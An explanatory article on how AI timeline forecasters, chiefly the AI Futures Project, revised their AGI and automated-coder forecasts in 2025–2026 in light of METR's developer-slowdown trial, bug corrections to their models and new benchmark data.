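# How AI timeline forecasters responded to field evidence of limited AI impact, 2025–2026

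## The forecasts and the field evidence in 2025

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters estimate when an AI will do all the programming at a leading AI company. Others estimate when an AI will match top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, which is roughly what many of them mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some rely on judgement alone, and others build quantitative models. By 2025 the best-known models used data mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring.

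Several pieces of field evidence published in 2025 were hard to reconcile with AI's benchmark scores. Field evidence here means trials with working professionals, scores on real paid projects, and employment and output statistics. In a randomized trial published in July, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. AI agents completed few of the paid freelance projects researchers gave them, and labor statistics barely changed. Forecasters then had to decide whether such results should change their predicted dates, and by how much.

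### From a benchmark score to a date

The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, defended its methods in *Beyond The Last Horizon* by saying that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". The line came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) chose human working time as a single scale to measure both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2025.

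They assembled 170 software and research tasks, from multiple-choice questions that take a person a few seconds to projects that take many hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. Success rates fell as the human time rose, and the team fitted a curve to that fall for each system:

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the system has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon.

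GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those years the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At the stricter standard of 80% success, horizons are four to six times shorter but double at about the same pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that if AI now succeeds at a task half the time, it will succeed four times in five about 14 months later.

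To get a date from the trend line, Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of one month of working time, or 167 hours, partly because new employees begin to justify their pay after about that long. That is 91 times o3's 110 minutes, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, reaching it would take 3.7 years, until around the end of 2028. The team's own central estimate is mid-2029, somewhat later because o3 was above the long-run trend. If the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continues, AI could reach the threshold in 2027 or even late 2026.

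The time horizon a milestone requires can matter as much to a forecast as the growth rate. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended the same METR trend to a milestone called the Superhuman Coder, an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic estimated that it would need an 80% time horizon of about six weeks of work, while Lifland estimated ten years. They started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used a median doubling time of four and a half months. At that constant pace, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold after ten doublings, at the end of 2028, and Lifland's after a little over sixteen, in the spring of 2031.

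Lifland's ten-year threshold was partly a correction for the difference between benchmark tasks and real jobs. He thought six months would be enough if the tasks matched the real mix of work and the human times came from the best people, working with strong incentives. The twentyfold difference comes from METR's more tractable tasks and the people it hired to set the human times.

Both authors gave some probability to each doubling taking less time than the last, and both let AI speed up the research that produces better AI. That speedup depends partly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers, where 1x means no effect and anything below 1x is a slowdown. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Faster programming doesn't speed up progress proportionally, because researchers also wait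 for computing power. The two authors thought a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. Still, anyone who builds a model of this kind has to estimate AI's current effect on real programming, and a field trial can contradict that estimate.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged limits to their scale. Real tasks rarely come with automatic scoring, and agents did worse on the messier tasks in the team's set, although they improved on these at a similar rate to the rest. The team also ran agents on some of METR's internal code changes, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a capable outsider two hours. Someone who knows the code might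 finish it in 20 minutes.

### Where the main forecasts stood in spring 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the forecast that drew the most attention, is a month-by-month story of how a fictional company might build a superhuman coder in 2027 and what could follow. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year (their mode), though several newspapers later reported it as a date they were confident of. Their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were later because the probability has a long tail that runs past 2050. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and 2031 for Lifland.

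Lifland's two models for the Superhuman Coder gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his all-things-considered forecast was 2030. He chose a later date to allow for the models being wrong or incomplete, and because other ways of estimating pointed to later dates.

At the slow end of the published forecasts, Ege Erdil put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He considered this view aggressive by most people's standards. He placed it between that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years, and that of economists such as William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a century. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours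 review of forecasts by five types of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | 80% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | | AI Futures Project |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman Coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| METR trend, extrapolated | One-month time horizon | mid-2029 | about two years wide | Kwa and colleagues |
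| Lifland | Superhuman Coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | | AI Futures Project |
| Three forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company | Superhuman Coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 | | Erdil |

The narrow interval in the METR row covers only noise in the data and choices of method. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to whether the trend will change and whether it carries over to real work.

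These forecasters already recognized, without evidence from a trial, that benchmark results ran ahead of practical use. In the forecast he published with Jurkovic, Lifland wrote that progress on easily checked benchmark tasks had kept surprising him, while the impact on the real world was "less than I would have expected". His median estimate was that AI would need six extra months to close part of that gap by learning to work from vague instructions without ready-made tests, and he thought anything from under one month to 45 months was plausible.

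### METR's developer trial

Earlier studies had mostly found that AI helps programmers. In one, developers finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server, which AI models had probably seen many times in training. Others looked at real jobs but counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can inflate without anyone finishing more work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how long developers took to complete real tasks defined in advance.

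METR ran the trial from February to June 2025 and published it in July. It recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, each developer had worked on their project for five years and had 1,500 changes accepted. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. AI was allowed on 136 of the 246 tasks and not on the other 110. When it was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and mainly used Claude 3.5 and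 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on fixes after a colleague had reviewed the code.

The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of completion time:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, used as a proxy for the task's difficulty. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1. On raw averages, tasks where AI was allowed took 34% longer than the others, but random assignment had left the AI group with slightly harder tasks, and adjusting for difficulty reduces the figure to 19%.

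| | Change in task time with AI | The same as coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast (34 people) | −39% | 1.6x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast (54 people) | −38% | 1.6x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.3x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The uplift column is the reciprocal of the time ratio. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the measured result, or an uplift of 0.98x to 0.72x. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

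The interval's lower bound of +2% is close to no effect, and a method that also accounts for the luck of which 16 developers took part gives a somewhat wider interval. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the slowdown METR measured is far larger. METR (2025) considered leading with that gap because it thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust finding than "AI slows down developers". It put the slowdown in the headline instead, reasoning that it had measured a real effect and should report it. The developers judged tasks reasonably well relative to one another. Their time forecasts correlated with the outcomes at about 0.6, and on the tasks where they expected AI to help most, they were no slower with it. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, even after weeks of practice. Estimates of coding uplift based on asking programmers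 risk the same error.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some support for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it did not help. They already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and old. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked the maintainers' unwritten knowledge, such as which odd line of code has to stay for older users. In the screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on tasks where AI was allowed checking and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it.

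The slowdown remained when the team varied the analysis. It was 25% when measured from screen recordings and 24% from self-reported hours for the same tasks. Excluding every developer who had left assigned tasks unfinished gave 21%. Even deliberately extreme assumptions about missing review times changed the estimate only to 14% or 23%. There is less evidence on whether practice with Cursor helps. The one developer thought to have more than 50 hours in Cursor was faster with AI, which suggested that skill might matter a great deal. After publication, a second developer, who had over 100 hours beforehand, reported a mistake in the survey. That developer had been slower with AI, and including both reduced the apparent 25% gain to about zero.

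The researchers cautioned that the trial was not evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers or people outside software, or that models of the near future would fail to speed up developers in this setting. They thought AI might well bring large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also worried that developers who rely heavily on AI may have chosen not to join, since participants had to give it up for half their tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the result a "snapshot" of early-2025 AI in one setting.

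METR acknowledged that the slowdown was to some extent in tension with its own time-horizon results. Part of the tension arises because the horizon compares AI with capable outsiders, while the trial paired it with people who had worked on the code for years. The standards of success also differ. When METR ran an AI agent on a small set of the trial's tasks, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. A typical benchmark would have scored many of those attempts as successes.

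Some of the forecasters already had ties to this research. Becker and colleagues thank Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt (an AI safety researcher who publishes his own timelines) and Ajeya Cotra (who wrote an influential timelines report in 2020) for comments on the design and drafts. Jurkovic is a co-author of the time-horizon paper. Some of them may have begun adjusting their views before July.

### Paid projects and labor statistics

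The trial measured people working with AI, while professional-task scores measure the AI alone. Researchers give an agent a job that a professional has done for pay, and judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and in 2025 agents completed few of them to that standard. Labor statistics are the broadest measure, and in 2025 employment and output figures changed little.

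An AI agent's low score and a flat employment figure can have different causes. An agent that fails a freelance project lacks some ability, at least with the tools it had at the time. Employment can stay flat even when AI is capable of the work, because firms have not yet bought it, permitted it or reorganised their work around it.

### How a field result can enter a forecast

The simplest way for field evidence to change a forecast is through an input value, as when a modeller replaces a guess about today's coding uplift with a measurement. This often moves the date less than one might expect, because present uplift matters mainly through the research it speeds up on the way to the milestone. A bug that Lifland and Jurkovic found gives a sense of scale. It had overstated the AI speed-ups between the present and the Superhuman Coder. In their worked example, the multiplier at the halfway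 point was about 3.1 instead of the intended 1.9. They estimated that the bug shifted the model's median by about nine months.

A modeller also cannot simply copy the trial's 0.84x into a model, because it was measured on maintainers of old open-source projects, and an AI company is a different workplace. A company that knew AI was slowing its engineers could tell them to stop using it, which would be a reason to set the minimum at 1x. But the developers in the trial did not know AI was slowing them, and 69% of them kept using Cursor after it ended.

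Field evidence can also serve as a check on forecasts. A model that projects future uplift implies a value for the present too. If the model gives 1.3x for spring 2025 and a good trial finds 0.84x, something is wrong, but the mismatch alone does not show what. The trial may have covered too narrow a group, or the model may link benchmark scores to usefulness too tightly. A written scenario can be tested the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues described mid-2025 AI agents as "in practice unreliable", which fits the field evidence well. They also described coding agents as "sometimes saving hours or even days". "Sometimes" makes that claim hard to refute, but the trial did not find such savings on average.

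A forecaster who keeps finding such mismatches may revise the model, either by extrapolating a direct measure of speed-up instead of a benchmark score or by adding terms for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic had already added such terms before the trial. Their second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the date when AI masters a set of research-engineering tasks and adds months for each missing skill, such as handling a very large codebase. Lifland trusted this method more than the trend alone because it accounts for those missing skills.

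A forecaster can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the final date by judgement. This is quick, and it can account for evidence that doesn't fit any of the model's parameters. But it is the hardest change to examine, because readers see only the new date and must trust the forecaster on how much the evidence contributed.

### Grounds for setting it aside

When AI time horizons double every seven months, any trial looks old by the time it is published. Developers finished most of the tasks in METR's trial in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 Opus came out. METR then ran a second trial, which many developers avoided because they did not want to work without AI. In February 2026 it judged that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. The objection that the first trial is out of date is therefore a serious one against the 2025 figure. But the same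 objection applies to every field study, since all of them take months, and a forecaster who relies on it each time will never learn anything from field evidence. The objection is stronger when the forecaster says which newer result would change the forecast.

Critics who call the trial unrepresentative start from its authors' own caveats. For a forecast about AI companies, the trial's relevance depends on how closely their engineers resemble the maintainers it studied. Like the maintainers, these engineers are experts working in large codebases they know, which is where AI helped least. But much of their work is writing new scripts and running experiments, and they can use new models before the public does.

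Slow adoption is a plausible explanation for flat employment figures, but it doesn't explain the trial's results well, because developers used the tools on about 84% of the recorded tasks that allowed them. It is still possible that people have the tools but lack the skill to use them well. The trial showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use, and the one sign of improvement beyond that point weakened after the second developer's correction.

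Finally, a forecaster can accept a result in full but deny that it bears on the milestone. A Superhuman Coder works without a human partner, so how useful an assistant was in 2025 might reveal little about when AI can work alone. Usefulness could also arrive late and suddenly. In the trial, three quarters of the developers read every line the AI wrote, and while they have to do that, a better AI saves them only part of the work. Once the code is reliable enough to go unread, the saving could jump. But a forecaster who argues this way cannot also use today's uplift to justify an earlier date. If a model assumes that AI-assisted research brings the milestone closer, present uplift is an input to the forecast, and measurements of it are relevant. The argument is weaker still against the Remote Labor Index when the milestone is Erdil's, the full automation of remote work, because the index samples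 that work.

### What counts as a response

A change in a forecast counts as a response to field evidence only if the forecaster's own text cites that evidence as a reason, because timing alone can mislead. In May 2025 Lifland published revised models whose medians for the Superhuman Coder were 15 and 18 months later than in April. If he had published them in August, the trial would have looked like the obvious cause, but he was responding to technical criticism. The largest single change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

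He next revised his forecast in July 2025, moving his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project gives the reason as "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". Downlift is the forecasters' word for a coding uplift below 1x, meaning that AI slows coding down. Field evidence therefore accounts for only part of the two-year change, and he did not say how much.

The rule will miss forecasters who took the evidence into account without saying so. It also depends on forecasters remembering why they changed their forecasts. In the same record, Lifland wrote "I forget why I updated" beside his mid-2024 shift from 2038 to 2035.

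## The AI Futures Project lengthens its forecast, April 2025 to January 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both moved their AGI dates back by more than two years between April 2025 and January 2026. METR published its developer trial partway through that period, and at the end of it the AI Futures Project released a new model that predicted the Superhuman Coder up to five years later than its April model had. The forecasters said the trial played only a small part in the delay.

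The AI Futures Project keeps a dated list of both men's median AGI forecasts, with quotations or notes explaining each change. In this list, AGI means what the project now calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Median for AGI | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028, from 2027 | Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument |
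| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031, from 2032 | The April models gave early dates |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and downlift |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's view |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Events somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | The new model's output, pushed back a year |
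| January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The new model's output, adjusted by judgement |

Kokotajlo never names a measurement of AI's effect on real work as a reason for a later date. His February change came five months before METR published the trial, and he said then that the slowdown in gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had probably shaped his intuitions. He talked with Greenblatt the day before his August change and said he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's view, so any field evidence behind that change reached him second-hand. In November he said things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, but didn't say whether he meant slow adoption, weak benchmark results or both.

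Only Lifland's July entry cites field evidence, and it also cites corrections to the model. How much those corrections could explain depends on what was wrong with the April model.

### Why the April model gave early dates

The time-horizon model was the simpler of the two models Lifland and Jurkovic published in April. Two assumptions made it project faster progress than a straight extrapolation of METR's trend.

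One was that doublings of the time horizon might get easier. Lifland gave 45% to this superexponential case and Jurkovic 40%, and in it each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 4.5 months, even infinitely many doublings then take a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In this case the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. It reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold after 37 months, compared with 73 months if every doubling took the same amount of time.

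Lifland explains the idea in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview. He expects AI to one day beat the best people at coding tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. He also thinks that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, because planning and noticing mistakes help with all long work. Neither argument establishes when the acceleration should become visible. Lifland said that he had set the 10% figure crudely in April, as something that seemed roughly reasonable.

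The other assumption was that AI would speed up AI research well before it could code alone. Lifland's median estimate was that a Superhuman Coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. For the years before then, the model interpolated a rising multiplier, where a multiplier of 2 meant that software progress went twice as fast. Both the interpolation and the way the model applied the multiplier turned out to be wrong.

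### What outside readers corrected

Peter Johnson, one of the model's early critics, suggested or inspired all the changes in Lifland's revision of 7 May 2025. The revision moved the time-horizon model's median 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029. Better treatment of diminishing returns accounted for 13 of those months. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so an AI that doubles researchers' output doesn't double the pace of progress indefinitely. Lifland also replaced the fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that started lower and rose as the time horizon got longer, which added about five months.

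In June a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the same models. The team rejected most of it but accepted several corrections. The one that changed the forecast dates most, by about nine months, was to the intermediate values of the research multiplier. When titotal ran the model backwards, it gave multipliers below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that older AI systems had slowed research down compared with having no AI. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 today to 7.5 at the Superhuman Coder, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5.

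With both readers' corrections and a few smaller ones, the time-horizon model gave November 2029 instead of August 2027. The chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

titotal's critique led to other repairs that did not affect the dates. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that a shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it supported superexponential growth. titotal showed that it points the other way, if it points anywhere, and they now mark the argument as mistaken. The team had also circulated a graph whose curve looked like the model's output but came from a simpler calculation, with a bug of its own. On superexponential growth itself, titotal's main target, the team moved in the opposite direction. Lifland later gave it about 90%.

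These corrections make it hard to attribute much of Lifland's two-year change in July to the trial. Together they had moved the model's median by 27 months, more than his personal forecast moved. He had already allowed for errors in the model, so the full 27 months need not have carried over to his forecast, and downlift may have added something. But he could have reached 2033 without downlift.

### How the December model works

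At the end of December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new model to replace the April models, with Automated Coder as its main coding milestone. An Automated Coder working alone gets as much coding done as a leading AI company's human programmers would without AI. A company that had one would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI.

The calculation still starts from METR's time horizons, but it tracks them against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computing power, effective compute doubles with no added chips. The team made this change because a trend over calendar time depends on how fast companies add chips and researchers. Lifland expects both to grow more slowly within a few years,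 since neither investment nor hiring can keep multiplying at the recent rate.

The team then extends the trend. Lifland's median estimates are that each doubling of the horizon needs 8% less growth in effective compute than the one before, and that the next doubling takes 5.5 months at the current pace. If effective compute keeps growing at today's rate, the horizon becomes infinite in 5.5 / (1 − 0.92), or about 69 months. The same formula gave 45 months in April.

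The extrapolation stops when the time horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. Lifland puts that at roughly 125 years of human working time, compared with the ten years he required for a Superhuman Coder in April. One reader called this "complete overkill", and Kokotajlo agreed and uses a much lower figure. The team uses time horizons in the model only to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs.

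To estimate how much AI helps before it reaches that level, the team assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The team sets the curve using its estimate of how much AI helps programmers today and the effective compute of the Automated Coder, the point at which the share reaches 100%.

To turn a share of tasks into a gain in labor, the model uses a formula that economists often use for automation:

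L = (∫ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

Gᵢ is the labor, human and AI together, that goes into task i, and L is the total coding labor that results. The negative exponent makes tasks poor substitutes for one another, so extra effort on the easy ones can't make up for neglecting the hard ones. If AI did a share f of the tasks instantly, using no computing power, and people moved to the rest, coding labor would be multiplied by (1 − f)^(−3/2). The multiplier is 1.4 when AI does a fifth of the tasks, 2.8 when it does half and 32 when it does nine tenths, so most of the gain comes after AI does well over half the tasks. In the model, AI labor also takes computing power, which makes the real gains smaller.

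The model then takes the square root of the gain in labor, because adding programmers speeds up a project less than proportionally. A labor gain of 2.8 becomes a speed-up of 1.7, and a gain of 32 becomes a speed-up of 5.6.

Faster coding still has to wait for experiments. The model combines coding speed with the computing power available for experiments, and a shortage of either holds back the whole. In the AXRP interview Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labor would speed up research by only about 15 times. The result is multiplied by research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to give total research effort R. Research effort then improves software efficiency S, the algorithmic part of effective compute:

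dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R

Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R / S^β. If AI doubles R, software efficiency at first grows twice as fast. But as S rises, the growth rate falls again if β is above zero, unless R keeps rising too. The April model did not account for these diminishing returns. As an extreme case, Lifland told the interviewer that an AI that would speed up today's research a million times would achieve very little in a field where nobody could improve the algorithms much further.

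Finally, the model multiplies software efficiency by the computing power used for training to get the new effective compute. This raises the share of coding tasks AI can do, and the cycle repeats. The team runs the model many times, drawing parameters from each forecaster's ranges. Lifland's settings give a median arrival date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo's give 2029.

### Where the five years came from

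The team compared the two models on the Superhuman Coder, the April milestone. The December milestone, the Automated Coder, is easier to reach, so comparing its date with the April date for the Superhuman Coder would have understated the change. A Superhuman Coder has to match a workforce in which every programmer is as good as the best one, works thirty times as fast and has thirty copies.

With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the April time-horizon model gives January 2027. The December model gives December 2031, almost five years later. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post splits this gap into four rounded parts, and the table separates out the benchmark evidence within the first.

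| Change | Delay | What kind of change it is |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | New benchmark evidence |
| Other parameter estimates | about 0.4 years | Mostly revised judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before the Superhuman Coder | about 2 years | Error correction and redesign |
| Slower growth in a leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year | Revised projections |
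| Computing power for experiments added as an input | about 1 year | Redesign |

The total depends on the starting point. If doublings take constant time, the April model gives September 2028, a gap of three and a quarter years. The team prefers the larger figure because the new model's median settings are superexponential, which makes that comparison closer.

The two-year item contains most of the errors. One is the assumption of no diminishing returns, which the team says it hadn't noticed it was making. The rest of the item comes from the middle values of the research multiplier, which are much lower in the new model. The bug that titotal's critique exposed explains about half of that difference. The other half reflects a change of approach, because even the April method as intended was more optimistic about early AI help than the new automation curve. The team doesn't say how the two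 years divide between diminishing returns and lower multipliers. On the old model, fixing diminishing returns and the bug moved the median by about 13 and nine months respectively. Effects measured on different models can't simply be added, but these two are large enough to explain most of the item.

New evidence accounts for a smaller share of the delay. The AI Futures Project ties only 0.6 years of it to a result that came in after April, a benchmark result. It notes that this result may overstate the slowdown because it leaves out the strong performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success rate. The year from slower growth in computing power and staff may also rest partly on new information. Even if all of that year does, new information accounts for about a third of the delay, and none of it measures AI's effect on work. The AI Futures Project says that improvements to its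 modelling changed its views more than new data did.

### Where the developer trial enters

In the opening paragraph of the same post, the authors attribute the later date in significant part to "being less bullish on pre-full-automation AI R&D speedups". They arrived at the lower speedups by fixing errors and changing a formula. METR's trial is not among their reasons, although its finding that AI was helping programmers less than expected could easily be mistaken for one.

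The dates also suggest that METR's trial did not prompt Lifland's correction for diminishing returns. He published it on 7 May, when METR was still collecting data. As a commenter on METR's drafts, he could have learned the result before the public did, but the trial had not yet produced one.

The trial does appear in a footnote to the new model's description. The authors write that many AI researchers say AI is speeding up their work, and that the true effect is unclear but probably above zero. They cite a survey in which Anthropic researchers claimed productivity gains of more than 100%, then cite the trial as evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. They don't adopt the trial's 0.84x as an estimate for AI companies.

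The team does need some estimate of present-day uplift, because it helps to determine the automation curve. The team's median was 1.8x, meaning AI was worth as much to a leading company as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The square-root rule converts this to a speed-up of √1.8, or about 1.34x. METR timed individual developers, so the trial's 0.84x should be compared with 1.34x. The 1.34x figure is also close to the 1.3x that METR's developers had predicted for themselves.

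That resemblance is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because the team was describing AI company staff and the tools of late 2025, and the trial covered neither. But the team had no good measurement for AI companies either. When a reader pressed the team on this, a member replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend.

If the team had taken the trial at face value and set present uplift to the minimum of 1x, the date would not have moved much at first. With Lifland's settings, the 1.34x speed-up in coding becomes only 1.1x in software research. If software accounts for about half of AI progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in April, the 1.1x adds about 5% to the overall pace. Removing it would slow progress by two or three weeks per year. The full effect on the date would be larger, since a lower starting point also lowers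 the curve for the following years. The main requirement, the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, would not change because it is derived from time horizons and doesn't depend on today's uplift.

A low figure for early 2025 could even support an earlier date for full automation. If AI gave programmers almost nothing in the spring of 2025 and a 1.8x gain by the end of the year, automation is rising steeply and will be complete sooner. The reader who pressed the team on its evidence argued along these lines. He supposed that AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, and he thought this already counted against the longest timelines in the team's range. The argument depends on a good estimate for the later date, which nobody had, and on the curve keeping its shape until full automation.

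So the trial did not cause the five-year delay in the model. It is documented as one reason for the change in Lifland's personal forecast in July, along with corrections that were large enough to explain the change on their own. It may also have kept the uplift setting below the gains that Anthropic's researchers reported, though the authors don't say how they weighed the two sources.

### What the forecasters did with the model's dates

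Both men adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model probably contains mistakes he hasn't found. He had made the same allowance in April and now thinks he was right to. He also worried that a shortage of training data could slow progress. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2085.

For AGI he adjusted in the opposite direction, to a date about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He expects these to shorten the time between an Automated Coder and AGI. His two adjustments partly cancel out, which is one reason a five-year change in a model's coding date corresponds to a change of about three and a half years in his AGI forecast.

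Kokotajlo wrote that the model clashed with his intuition that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, then added a year for caution, which put his median for the Automated Coder in 2030. He also tested the most important assumption by switching to a plain exponential trend. With his other settings unchanged, the Automated Coder then arrives in 2034, five years later than his model's median. If he also uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI models, it arrives in 2030.

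He also considered evidence from outside the benchmarks, which did not push him towards later dates. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI labor had begun to speed things up. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. He gave this extrapolation some weight, though less than he gave the model. Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, which is closer to real use than a benchmark score, but it doesn't measure how much more work they get done.

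Kokotajlo also called coding uplift a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, "if only we had the data", and imagined having a good study every six months. With reliable data from such studies, he would at least refit the model's parameters and might rebuild the model around uplift. This is a stronger position than calling the trial out of date, because it commits him to using later trials whatever their results. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model that starts from present-day uplift.

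### How the press reported the change

The new model drew press coverage in January 2026, much of which got the size of the change in the forecast wrong. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project responded by listing errors in the coverage.

The most misleading comparison set the forecasters' old most likely year, 2027, against a median from the new model. The two would differ even if nobody had changed their mind, because the forecasts have a long tail. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, but the site used Lifland's settings by default, and Lifland had always expected later dates than Kokotajlo. A headline figure produced this way mixes a change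 of statistic and a change of forecaster with a real revision. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

The team accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its new most likely year or its old medians. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* explaining that its authors had never been confident of 2027.

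## The AI Futures Project builds developer speed-up into its model, February to November 2026

In January 2026 Kokotajlo thought coding uplift would be a better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, but he lacked the data. By August he and his colleagues were extrapolating it anyway, using a field trial, staff surveys and private estimates. They moved their dates earlier in each forecast they published that year. In November they moved the dates into 2027 because of an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

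| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

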